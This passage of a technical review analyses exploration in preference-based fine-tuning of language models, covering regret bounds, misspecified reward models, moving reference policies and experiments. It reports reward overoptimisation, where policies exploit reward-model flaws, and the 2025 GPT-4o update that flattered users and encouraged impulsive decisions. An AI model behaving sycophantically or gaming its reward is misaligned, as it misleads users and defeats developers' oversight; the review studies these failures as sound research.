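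The first condition, compactness, means roughly that a finite list of reward functions can approximate the whole class as closely as one likes. Linear and neural reward models with bounded weights normally satisfy it. The second is a margin: in every reward function in the class, the best response to almost every prompt leads all others by at least some fixed amount Δ. The online proof has four steps:

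1. Two reward functions that differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere rank the same response first. By compactness, the class therefore contains only finitely many different choices of best responses, and one round's regret is either zero or above some positive minimum.
2. A function with positive regret must predict some comparisons between responses from π₀ wrongly. Compactness again gives a positive minimum, γ₀, for how much worse than the truth it fits such comparisons on average.
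3. If centred rewards lie between −B and B, the current policy gives every response at least e^(−2ηB) of its probability under π₀. Each new pair therefore provides at least e^(−4ηB) · γ₀ of evidence against the wrong function on average.
4. The evidence accumulates in proportion to the number of rounds, so the chance that a wrong function still fits best falls exponentially, and the sum over all rounds is finite.

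The offline proof doesn't need the third step, because the data already come from π₀. Its constants therefore don't depend on η.

### What the margin rules out

Kang's condition requires every function the learner might fit to have a clear winner for each prompt. This is much stronger than assuming it of the true reward alone, which would be reasonable. Suppose one candidate function ranks A first for some prompt and another ranks B first. If gradually changing the weights turns one function into the other, then somewhere along the way two responses tie for first place, and the function at that point has no margin. A class of linear rewards whose weights can take any value in a box can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its functions rank the same response first for each prompt, which leaves the learner nothing to find out. The same holds for a neural network whose weights can vary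 freely within a range. The theorem is informative only for classes with gaps between functions, such as a finite list of candidates.

A further difficulty is that a language model can usually write its best answer with or without a particular comma for almost the same reward. Kang's defence is that people can't reliably detect such small differences, so a model of their preferences may treat the two versions as one response. This is sensible for commas, but less so for two good answers that differ in substance but are about equal in quality.

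The total regret also depends on the size of the lead, which the margin obscures. With two equally likely responses and a small η, a learner that ranks them by their wins so far ranks the worse one first for about 4/g² rounds, where g is the true lead. Each of these rounds adds g to the regret, so the total is about 4/g, or 40 for a lead of 0.1 and 400 for a lead of 0.01. No single constant bounds the total for every lead. Over T rounds, the total is largest when the lead is of order 1/√T, and it is then of order √T.

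### How large the fixed limit is

Even in the simplest class, Kang's limit is far above the actual regret. Suppose there are two equally likely responses, A and B, and only two candidate reward functions, one with A ahead by 1 and the other with B ahead by 1. Suppose also that ties always go to the wrong candidate. The number of wins then determines which candidate fits best, so the expected regret can be calculated exactly.

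| | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual temperature-zero regret | 8.4 | 32,000 |
| Limit from the theorem | 895,000 | 4 × 10²¹ |

The actual figure rises because at η = 10 the learner gets an informative pair only about once every 11,000 rounds. The limit rises much faster because the third step of the proof weakens the evidence by a factor that the fourth step then squares.

Kang's appendix on general preference models has a better argument for finite classes. It uses the ratio of each wrong candidate's likelihood to the true one's, whose expected square root shrinks in every round. It needs no margin, because a finite list of candidates always has a smallest difference between the truth and a candidate with positive regret. The same argument would lower the limit in the two-response example to 131 at η = 1 and to 8.6 billion at η = 10. Much of the enormous constant therefore comes from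 the proof, but the exponential growth with η is real in this example.

### Kang's simulation

Kang tests the prediction on the kind of problem that Wu and colleagues simulated, with six responses and a reward built from products of prompt and response features. The online experiment used η values of 1, 2 and 3, with 50 runs of 200 rounds for each. The fitted reward ranked the right response first for almost all prompts well before round 100, and total temperature-zero regret then stopped growing. Kang also plots online DPO, but those curves use the same runs, so they are not a separate test.

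The offline experiment had 200 runs. Between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve explained 87.5 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of average regret, against 65.6 per cent for a curve proportional to 1/n. The fitted exponential is about 0.0001 at 100 comparisons and then halves roughly every 144 comparisons. The two curves therefore differ in how the last rare errors disappear, after nearly all the learning is done.

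The problem was also easy. Kang fixed a bank of 20,000 random prompts and generated random problems until one had a lead of at least 0.2 on every prompt. The 47th passed, with a smallest lead of 0.2703 and an average of 1.9. With this kind of reward, the lead shrinks to zero wherever the best response changes between neighbouring prompts, so a smallest lead of 0.27 across so many random prompts suggests that a single response was best for nearly all of them.

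Kang acknowledges that the numerical fit is not exact and that the fitted class violates the margin condition, because it includes a reward function that scores all responses equally. The violation is encouraging in one respect, because the learner succeeded without the margin condition, which is the hardest assumption to defend. But the online runs only go up to η = 3, and the theory predicts long delays only for larger values.

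### The responses people read during training

Total regret in an ordinary bandit usually grows like log T even when the best arm has a clear lead, because the learner has to keep testing inferior arms and each test adds to the regret. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that bounded regret generally needs some additional structure that produces exploration implicitly. Greedy sampling gets this structure from the Gibbs policy, which keeps producing inferior responses that temperature-zero regret doesn't count.

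The same paper extends the measure to many users with different tastes, whose rewards combine shared features with personal weights. Regret stays bounded if the users are diverse enough that their choices reveal every error in the shared features that could change a best response. Otherwise, free sampling is not enough to keep regret bounded, and every learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least logarithmically.

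The omitted regret is easy to calculate in the example with two candidate functions. Both responses in each pair come from the current policy, ties again go to the wrong candidate, and the totals cover a million rounds.

| | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature-zero regret | 8.4 | 32,000 |
| KL-regularised regret | 3.6 | 32,000 |
| Reward lost in the responses people read | 538,000 | 64,000 |

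At η = 1 the learner soon ranks the two responses correctly, and both kinds of regret are tiny. People still read the worse response 27 per cent of the time, because the optimal policy itself produces it that often. At η = 10 the policy almost never produces the worse response once the ranking is right, and nearly all of the loss occurs while the ranking is wrong. Both kinds of regret are far lower at η = 1, but over a million rounds people read much better responses at η = 10.

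The KL-regularised regret that Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues bound also leaves out the second response in each pair. Xiong and colleagues define two regrets that make the difference visible. The first adds up the main policy's shortfalls,

Σₜ [J(π⋆) − J(πₜ¹)],

and the second averages the shortfalls of both policies,

Σₜ [J(π⋆) − ½J(πₜ¹) − ½J(πₜ²)].

For the version of their algorithm that collects one comparison per round, they prove that both are at most of order √T. The second bound holds because the enhancer, the policy that seeks out uncertainty, may move away from the main policy only as far as the uncertainty justifies. Its additional shortfall is at most twice the margin of error on the reward difference between the two policies. This margin shrinks as data accumulate, so the enhancer's responses improve too.

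If the second response always comes from π₀, its quality never improves. With two equally likely responses, rewards of 1 and 0 and η = 1, π₀ falls short of the regularised optimum by 0.12 a round. The first regret excludes this shortfall. The second includes half of it, or about 60,000 over a million rounds, however good the main policy becomes. The regularised shortfall also understates the loss to people reading the responses, since the average reward under π₀ is 0.5 below that of the best response. It leaves out 0.27 of this loss because the optimal policy also falls that far below the best response, and another 0.11 because the optimal policy incurs a KL penalty and π₀ does not.

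Whether the omission matters depends on who reads the responses. Xiong and colleagues say they need not worry about the second policy's shortfall because they aim to find a good model. They have in mind Anthropic and Meta, where crowdworkers compared outputs from fresh models roughly once a week. A crowdworker gets the same pay for reading a bad answer as for a good one, so it is appropriate there to count only the final model's regret. If a company collects comparisons from its customers, every poor answer makes the product less useful to them, so the relevant total is the true reward lost across both responses.

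## What happens when the reward model is wrong or the reference policy moves

The regret bounds so far assume that the learner's class of reward models contains the true reward function (realisability) and that people's choices reflect what they value. If either assumption fails, a reward estimate can stay wrong even if the learner compares every pair of responses. The bounds for greedy sampling also require a fixed reference policy, but many training pipelines replace it after every round.

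### Errors that more comparisons cannot correct

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. The medium answer is worth 1 to readers. The other two are worth 0, because the short answer omits too much and the long one makes the main point hard to find. The reference policy π₀ produces all three equally often.

A learner that gives each answer its own score may underrate the medium answer because that answer lost a few early comparisons. Exploration corrects this error, because the answer's estimated reward gets closer to its true reward as people compare it with the others more often.

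Suppose the reward model can only multiply an answer's length (0, 1 or 2) by a weight, and people prefer the medium answer to the short and long ones equally strongly. Comparisons with the short answer favour a positive weight, while comparisons with the long answer favour a negative one. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit is a weight of zero. The learner then produces all three answers equally often, but even with this much exploration it never learns that the medium answer is best.

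People's choices can also mislead the learner. Suppose people compare answers in a hurry and favour longer ones because they look thorough, choosing as if the short, medium and long answers had rewards of 0, ½ and 1. They then choose the long answer over the medium one 62 per cent of the time, and more data only make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking.

| Source of the error | Scores after unlimited comparisons (short, medium, long) | Regret per round, η = 1 | Regret per round, η = 10 |
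|---|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model sees only length | 0, 0, 0 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| People favour longer answers | 0, ½, 1 | 0.22 | 0.99 |

The table measures regret against the true values, whereas the theorems measure it against the reward function behind people's choices, which would give the last row zero regret. The reward model that uses only length fits the biased choices perfectly, so a developer can't rule out this error by checking how well the model predicts new choices.

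Exploration has some effect when the class is too simple, because which wrong function fits best depends on the data. A learner that compares only the short and medium answers would settle on a weight of 1, score the long answer at 2 and lose 0.47 a round at η = 1. Adding comparisons with the long answer reduces the loss to 0.12, the lowest that any weight can achieve.

### Regret when no candidate is right

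Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, work out how much worse learning can get when the function class does not contain the true reward function. For each candidate function, they take its largest error on any prompt and response. The misfit ζ is the smallest of these errors. In the example with lengths, ζ is ½ if the model may also add a constant, because the closest function then gives all three answers a score of ½.

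Their algorithm is KL-UCB, the optimistic learner that observes numerical rewards, with ζ added to its exploration bonus. The addition keeps the estimate plus the bonus at or above the true reward, which the proof for KL-UCB needs. Hong and colleagues state that total regret is at most of order

η · [d · log(N·T/δ) + T · ζ²],

where d is the eluder dimension, N the number of candidates and δ the probability that the bound fails. With ζ = 0, this is the earlier bound for KL-UCB. Otherwise the learner may lose about ηζ² in every round, however much data it collects. At η = 10, a misfit of 0.01 adds about 1,000 to the bound over a million rounds, and a misfit of 0.1 adds about 100,000.

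The misfit is squared because regret is quadratic in the reward error. Without a KL penalty, a learner could confuse two responses whose true rewards differ by slightly less than 2ζ, and so lose nearly 2ζ a round. For ζ = 0.01, that is nearly 0.02 a round, compared with 0.001 for the regularised learner at η = 10. Strong regularisation therefore reduces the effect of a poor reward class, though it also gives the learner a less ambitious target.

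The proof in the appendix seems to support only a weaker bound, in which d also multiplies T · ζ². Squared misfits on past observations can add up to T · ζ², so the learner's margins of error must be wide enough to allow for them. The squared margins can then sum to about d · T · ζ² over all rounds, but one lemma doesn't account for the wider margins. With d = 100, the extra 1,000 in the example would become 100,000.

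The algorithm also needs ζ as an input. Hong and colleagues suggest running copies with different guesses of ζ and using an existing method to select among them. They leave comparisons between responses to future work and do not analyse greedy sampling. Applied to numerical rewards, the averaging argument of Wang and colleagues would add a term of order η · e^(2η) · T · ζ² to the bound for a greedy learner. At η = 10, the exponential factor would make this bound useless even for a tiny misfit.

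For a language model, ζ is a strict measure, because a single absurd text with a badly wrong score makes it large even if no policy ever writes that text. Hong and colleagues suggest, as a next step, a measure based on the responses the learner actually produces. They also warn that a KL penalty may not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where a few responses have enormous overestimates. Because the Gibbs policy is exponential in the reward, a large enough overestimate can make a response likely however rare it is under π₀.

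### When each policy becomes the next reference

Kang and Wang and colleagues prove their guarantees for a learner that always computes the KL penalty relative to the original π₀. In iterative DPO, however, developers often use the policy from one round as the reference for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that a policy distorted by noisy preferences then carries its bias into the next round's objective, where the error may grow.

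The growth follows from the formula for the update. Under a penalty measured from the previous policy, as *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) sets out for reinforcement learning in general, the new policy is the previous one reweighted by the exponential of the estimated value. In the notation used here,

πₖ₊₁(a) ∝ πₖ(a) · exp(η R̂ₖ(a)).

Applying this k times, starting from π₀, gives

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(η · [R̂₀(a) + R̂₁(a) + … + R̂ₖ₋₁(a)]).

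Suppose η = 1 and the reward model scores a good response A 0.5 lower than the only alternative, B, in every round. With a fixed reference, the odds of A against B fall once, by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.6. With a moving reference, they fall by this factor in every round and the exponents add up, so after 20 rounds the odds are exp(10), or about 22,000, times lower than under π₀. The table assumes that π₀ produces A and B equally often and that both responses in a pair come from the current policy.

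| Updates | Average wait for a comparison of A with B, fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 pairs | 2.1 pairs |
| 5 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 75 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 11,014 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 243 million |

Twenty updates at η = 1 therefore have the same effect as one update at η = 20. A developer who checked only the KL divergence between successive policies would see a small step each time.

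A moving reference also makes permanent lock-in possible, because it removes the minimum that a fixed reference sets on each response's probability. If the learner collects one pair per update and has underrated A by the same amount for 20 updates, the chance that it ever compares A with B again is about 1 in 4,300, however long training continues. With 1,000 pairs per update, the chance is about 1 in 5.

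Large batches help much more if they come early. With 1,000 pairs per update, the learner compares A with B about 500 times before its first update and about 2,000 times before its sixth. That is enough data to correct an unlucky start, so an error that lasts 20 rounds in such a run probably comes from the reward class or from people's choices.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) interpolates between the two kinds of reference with a parameter α, which gives the original reference policy at α = 0 and the current policy at α = 1. If the interpolation averages log-probabilities, a constant reward estimate eventually has 1/(1 − α) times the effect it would have with a fixed reference. The effective η is then twice the nominal η at α = 0.5 and ten times the nominal η at α = 0.9. Any α below 1 keeps the probability of every response above a positive lower bound, though that bound can be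 very small.

Compounding is useful when the reward model is right. Suppose π₀ produces the best response once in a million draws and its estimated lead is 1. At η = 1, a fixed reference raises its odds only by a factor of 2.7, while a moving reference makes it more likely than all other responses combined after 14 updates. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) argues similarly for updating the reference when training a model that reads images and text. Its later training stages contain preferred answers that the original model gives almost no probability, and a fixed reference makes them very hard to learn.

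Errors can also add up more slowly than in the example. If the reward estimate were wrong by 0.5 in a random direction each round, independently of earlier rounds, the errors after 20 rounds would typically add up to about 2.2 instead of 10, and the odds would be off by a factor of about 9 instead of 22,000. *StaQ* (2025) examines how errors average out in reinforcement learning and points out that successive errors are seldom independent, because developers reuse the same network and overlapping data. In its tests on simple environments, the average of recent errors still fell below the latest error as training went on.

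An RLHF learner that refits to all its comparisons reuses nearly the whole dataset each time, so its errors are closely related across rounds. Pooling the data makes each error smaller, but averaging over rounds then cancels little of what remains. Errors from biased choices or a reward model that is too simple tend to point the same way every round, so they hardly cancel at all.

### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

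In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) test how well language models recover from early errors. Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the score from the learned reward model but makes responses worse by people's standards.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trains reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters to learn its preferences. The difference in size is meant to imitate real training, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. The set-up therefore includes some misfit by design, but it can't show what happens when the judges themselves are biased.

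The language model had 410 million parameters. Training ran for four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds per method. In each round:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them.
2. A fresh reward model learned from these choices, either alone or together with data from earlier rounds.
3. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO trained a policy on the new reward for 6,000 steps.

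Wolf and colleagues compare three starting points for each round of PPO: the original fine-tuned model, the previous round's final policy, and a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies.

Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice. After one round, the average gold-model score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at such divergences. Training the reward model on the combined data from all rounds gave the best results.

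Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked worst. These runs overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that combined their data in the same way but restarted from the original model improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues say the first set of runs failed because prolonged training had reduced the policy's entropy, leaving too little variety in its responses.

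The blend improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover. It worked much better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it could match or outperform restarting after more rounds. Restarting also limits progress, because each round has to repeat the earlier optimisation and can move the policy only as far as one round of training allows.

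These results fit the argument about compounding, but the KL penalty probably had little effect on them. Its weight was 0.0001 (an η of 10,000 on the reward model's own scale), so a divergence of 200 reduces the objective by only 0.02. The number of PPO steps was the main limit on each round, so the study compares moving and fixed starting points more than moving and fixed penalties. The practical effect is similar, since a policy that continues from its predecessor also starts without the responses that predecessor had stopped producing.

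### What fresh comparisons correct

A common reply to worries about wrong reward models is that a developer can keep collecting data and refitting. The strong results for restarted policies support this. A policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model produces many responses that show the flaw, and people then judge those responses. Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward narrowed with each round.

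This correction works better for overrated responses than for underrated ones. A learner that observes numerical rewards produces overrated responses often, so it soon corrects their estimated rewards. It rarely produces underrated responses, so it gets little data to correct those estimates. When the feedback consists of comparisons, correcting even an overrated response requires comparing it with a different kind of response. Data from earlier rounds help by keeping a wider range of responses in the training set.

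The example with three lengths shows another reason to keep old data. Suppose η = 10, the reference is fixed, and the learner refits the length-only reward model to the latest batch alone. If the first batch compares short and medium answers, the learner gives length a weight of 1 and writes long answers almost exclusively. Nearly all the informative pairs in its next batch then compare long and medium answers. People prefer the medium ones, so the weight becomes −1 and the learner switches to short answers. Given large enough batches, it keeps alternating between long and short answers and hardly ever writes the medium one. If one dataset held equal numbers of both comparisons, the weight would be zero and the alternation would stop, though the medium answer would still get only a third of the probability.

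Wolf and colleagues describe how repeated refitting could end at a performatively stable reward model. If a developer optimises a policy for such a model and retrains on the policy's responses, the result is the same reward model. They note that training is not guaranteed to converge to one, because a small change in the reward can change a PPO policy a great deal. A stable model can also be wrong. In the length example, equal scores lead to a uniform policy, and retraining on that policy's data gives equal scores again.

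In the experiments, improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every method. The larger reward models did consistently better, which suggests that limited capacity caused part of the remaining error. However, a larger model may also learn more from the same number of comparisons.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Refitting the reward model on fresh data doesn't help when people's choices don't reflect what they value, because the new choices have the same bias. OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began rolling it back to an earlier version on 28 April.

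In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI said there that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

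OpenAI blames user feedback only in part. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It gives no figures for the signals' weights or each change's effect.

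A small change in the weights of a combined reward can reverse which answer the policy favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 above a flattering one, and user ratings score it 1 below. If ratings make up 30 per cent of the combined reward, the candid answer scores 0.05 higher overall. At 40 per cent, it scores 0.1 lower. With η = 100, the odds go from about 150 to 1 for the candid answer to about 22,000 to 1 against it.

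OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if their immediate reactions were part of the problem. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

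The case is not an example of lock-in, because the trouble did not come from answers that users never got to compare. A larger trial of the same kind would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing that approval was a poor guide. OpenAI's planned remedies use other evidence. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test specifically for sycophancy, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

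## What experiments with language models show

Most experiments that compare exploration methods use a large reward model in place of people. Its choices are correct by definition, so these experiments leave out the problem OpenAI had with its users. They measure how highly the reward model scores a smaller language model after a given number of comparisons. If lock-in matters in practice, a greedy learner should need far more comparisons to reach the same score than one that explores.

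### Choosing two responses out of a hundred

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reported what they believed to be the first substantial benefit from active exploration in tuning a large language model. They kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote the responses. The judge was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human comparisons that Anthropic had published. Each round had four steps:

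1. Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses to each of 32 prompts.
2. An exploration rule picked two candidates per prompt.
3. The judge chose between them at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities.
4. The learner updated its reward model on the most recent 3,200 comparisons.

In the final test, the learner again drew 100 candidates and returned the one its reward model scored highest. The measure was how often the judge preferred this response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano, averaged over 2,048 new prompts and five random seeds.

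The simplest rule, passive exploration, samples two responses from Gemini Nano without using the reward model. Boltzmann exploration picks candidates with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). Since the candidates come from the reference policy, this is roughly greedy sampling with η = 1/τ. Small values of τ, and therefore large values of η, worked best.

The other two rules use an ensemble of ten small networks that each estimate the reward separately. Infomax picks the pair of responses for which the networks' predicted outcomes differ most. Double Thompson sampling picks the response that one randomly chosen network ranks first, then draws further networks until one ranks a different response first. If nine networks rank B first and one ranks A first, the rule compares A with B about 96 per cent of the time, because it allows 30 draws. A good response that most of the ensemble underrates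 therefore keeps appearing in the data as long as at least one network ranks it first.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000. The passive learner never uses what it has learned to choose its data, so this result doesn't show how much double Thompson sampling improves on greedy sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues call the improvement over Boltzmann exploration large, but they show it only as a curve.

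Two further results suggest that the gain came from the choice of pairs. After 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble predicted individual choices about as well as the single network did, so it was not simply a better reward model. Infomax, which used the same kind of ensemble, did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, possibly because it kept selecting responses that were uncertain but clearly not the best.

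The experiment can't show what happens when the reference policy gives good responses very low probability, because every candidate came from Gemini Nano. A response with a probability of one in a million would appear among the 100 candidates for about one prompt in 10,000, whatever the exploration rule. Picking the best of 100 also keeps the final policy close to the reference, with a KL divergence of at most log 100 − 0.99, or about 3.6.

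### How much of the tenfold saving comes from exploration

The same group at Google DeepMind later trained the language model as well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open Google model, and a judge based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had 200,000 training prompts and asked for one comparison on each. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF with 200,000.

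This saving comes from several changes together. Offline RLHF collects all its pairs from the initial model, whereas the best method updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, adds a correction that stabilises training, and selects pairs by their uncertainty. A fair test of exploration would compare the best method with the group's own online learner, which has the same updates and correction but doesn't select pairs by uncertainty. Both draw 16 responses from the current policy. The online learner sends two of them to the judge at random, while the best method sends the pair on which an ensemble of 100 networks disagrees most.

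Asghari and colleagues plot separate curves for these two learners and conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains, but they don't state how many labels exploration alone saves. They do rule out the possibility that the exploring learner does better only because its main reward estimate comes from a small multilayer network instead of a linear formula. Giving this network to the other learners did not improve them.

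The policy update raises the probability of a response in proportion to p − ½, where p is its estimated chance of beating the other response in the pair. In earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. The group prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to p − ½. This stabilising correction contains no information about uncertainty. Without it, a greedy learner would have done much worse than the exploring one for reasons unrelated to the data it collected, and the gap could have been mistaken for a failure to explore.

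Selecting pairs by uncertainty may also help mainly by avoiding near-duplicates. In one example, the task is to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral." A rule that needs much less compute, such as choosing the two responses that differ most in meaning, would also have avoided the first pair. Random selection from 16 draws is therefore a rather weak baseline on prompts with short answers.

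The 2026 method selects pairs in essentially the same way as infomax, although infomax lost in 2024. The source of the candidates may explain the difference in results. In 2024 they always came from the initial model, so infomax could waste comparisons on bad responses. The 2026 candidates came from a policy that kept improving, which presumably eliminated most bad responses before selection began.

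The abstract also gives a much larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fit the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. They then predict that a million comparisons with exploration would match a billion without it. The longest offline run had 200,000 comparisons, so the prediction goes 5,000 times beyond the data. Together with the tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons, it implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring learner. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million comparisons would be about 230-fold, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500-fold.

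The set-up also differs from the theory in two ways that matter for lock-in. The penalty keeps the policy near a moving average of its own past parameters, so the reference drifts. And when the learner collects data, it samples each token from only the five most likely. Any response that needs a token outside those five has zero probability, whereas a Gibbs policy would always give it some chance. In principle, this learner could therefore lock itself in permanently.

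### Bonuses in the training loss

Most other experiments build exploration into the training loss, as XPO does. They typically train a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters with three rounds of iterative DPO plus an exploration bonus, and a reward model labels the pairs. The baseline is iterative DPO without the bonus.

Li and colleagues tested their family of bonuses on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Instruct, with an eight-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested DEPO on Llama-3-8B with a different judge. Both groups also ran XPO. The table gives win rates in per cent after the third round. The third row shows the score on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark of 805 everyday requests. The other rows show wins against the initial model according to the training judge.

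| Experiment | DPO without a bonus | XPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, held-out prompts | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 74.1 ± 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.2 ± 0.5 | 91.6 ± 0.4 | 92.8 ± 0.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 score | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama | 73.1 | 72.4 | 74.3 to 75.0 |
| Li and colleagues, Mistral | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.7 to 81.0 |

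XPO was designed to remove an exponential delay, but here it changes the judge's win rate by between −0.7 and +1.3 points. The only larger gain is two points on AlpacaEval 2. Two other bonuses from the same family did no better in tests by Li and colleagues. SELM scored 1.1 points above plain DPO on Llama and 0.9 below it on Mistral, while VPO scored 1.5 below it on Llama and matched it on Mistral. These runs have no error bars, so differences of this size could be chance.

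The new methods beat the baseline in every row, but each paper was testing a method it had itself introduced. Most of the null results are for methods that someone else had proposed. The gains may still be real, but developers naturally spend more effort tuning the method they are introducing. Tuning matters for DEPO, which won 74.1 per cent of comparisons on held-out prompts with the chosen bonus weight. It won 72.2 per cent with a tenth of that weight and 72.4 per cent with twice the weight, both slightly below DPO without any bonus.

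The two groups' figures for XPO also provide little independent evidence when combined with those of Chen and colleagues. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, DPO's final win rate and average scores on AlpacaEval prompts are the same as in Chen and colleagues' paper, which used the same set-up. In the test of where the second response should come from, DEPO's average scores when one response comes from the reference policy are −4.09 and −2.63, exactly the numbers that Chen and colleagues printed for DPO without a bonus. Two different algorithms are unlikely to produce the same pair of scores to the second decimal place.

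### What the DEPO bonus changes

DEPO is especially relevant here because its bonus depends on the comparisons collected so far, whereas XPO's depends on the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues designed DEPO to prevent mistakes similar to lock-in.

DEPO represents each response by a list of 512 numbers computed from the language model's internal activations. For a pair of responses, let ψ be the difference between their lists. The method keeps the matrix

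V = λI + Σᵢ ψᵢψᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over past comparisons, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty of a new pair is √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

This is the usual measure for linear rewards, and DEPO computes it cheaply. Under that assumption Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T that improves when the pairs cover all directions well. The practical version, however, uses the uncertainty in a way that seems too weak to matter. It adds to the DPO objective the term

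α · Σᵢ σ((1/η) · log(π(a′ᵢ)/π₀(a′ᵢ)) + bᵢ),

where a′ᵢ is the second response in pair i and bᵢ is the pair's rescaled uncertainty. The rescaling sets bᵢ to about 0.02 for a typical pair. Since bᵢ does not depend on the policy π, it can only alter how strongly the term pushes on a response already in the data. That strength is proportional to the slope of the logistic function, and moving its argument by 0.02 changes the slope by at most 2 per cent.

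A pair ten times as uncertain as the typical one could change the push by about a fifth. But if the code follows the printed formula, most of the difference between DEPO and plain DPO must come from the rest of the term, from tuning or from chance. The pairs that DEPO collected did cover more directions. On a measure of how evenly the pairs spread over the 512 dimensions, where 1 is perfectly even, DEPO scored 0.81, XPO 0.75 and DPO 0.73. This doesn't show whether DEPO corrected any wrong reward estimates.

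Only one test did not use a simulated judge. Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, and labelled as preferred whichever of two programs passed more test cases. After three rounds, DEPO solved 62.5 per cent of easy problems, 18.8 per cent of medium ones and 9.7 per cent of hard ones at the first attempt. DPO solved 57.6, 14.5 and 8.7 per cent. The gains on easy and medium problems are larger than most of those in the table above, and they can't be due to a biased judge because the preferences came from running the code. But the results have no error bars, and the gain is smallest on the hard problems, where good answers are probably rarest.

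### When correct answers are rare

Li and colleagues designed an experiment for that case. They took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the initial model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve in two attempts. They trained the model on the remaining 12,000, with and without their bonuses, and used a program that checks answers to label the pairs. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a test problem was correct.

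| Test | DPO | Three bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8 to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6 to 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2 to 29.5% |

All three bonuses improve scores on all three tests, and the improvement is clearer than on everyday prompts, as expected from the coverage argument. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of five or six points amounts to fewer than two problems.

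The score also favours variety. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem on each attempt gets at least one of 16 attempts right on 81 per cent of problems. A model that always solves 20 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest is right twice as often on a single attempt, but scores only 20 per cent. A bonus that makes answers more varied could therefore raise the score without making a typical answer better.

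The selected problems could be much easier than the theory's hard cases. A problem that the model solves in one attempt out of five still has a 64 per cent chance of passing the filter. The lower bound for online DPO requires a good response that appears perhaps once in a million draws. On such problems, a learner would have almost no correct answers to compare at the start.

On everyday prompts, the bonuses made the policy sample more responses that were unlikely under the reference policy, but such responses aren't necessarily informative. The overall variety of the text barely changed. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2 per cent with DPO and between 84.2 and 84.5 per cent with the bonuses.

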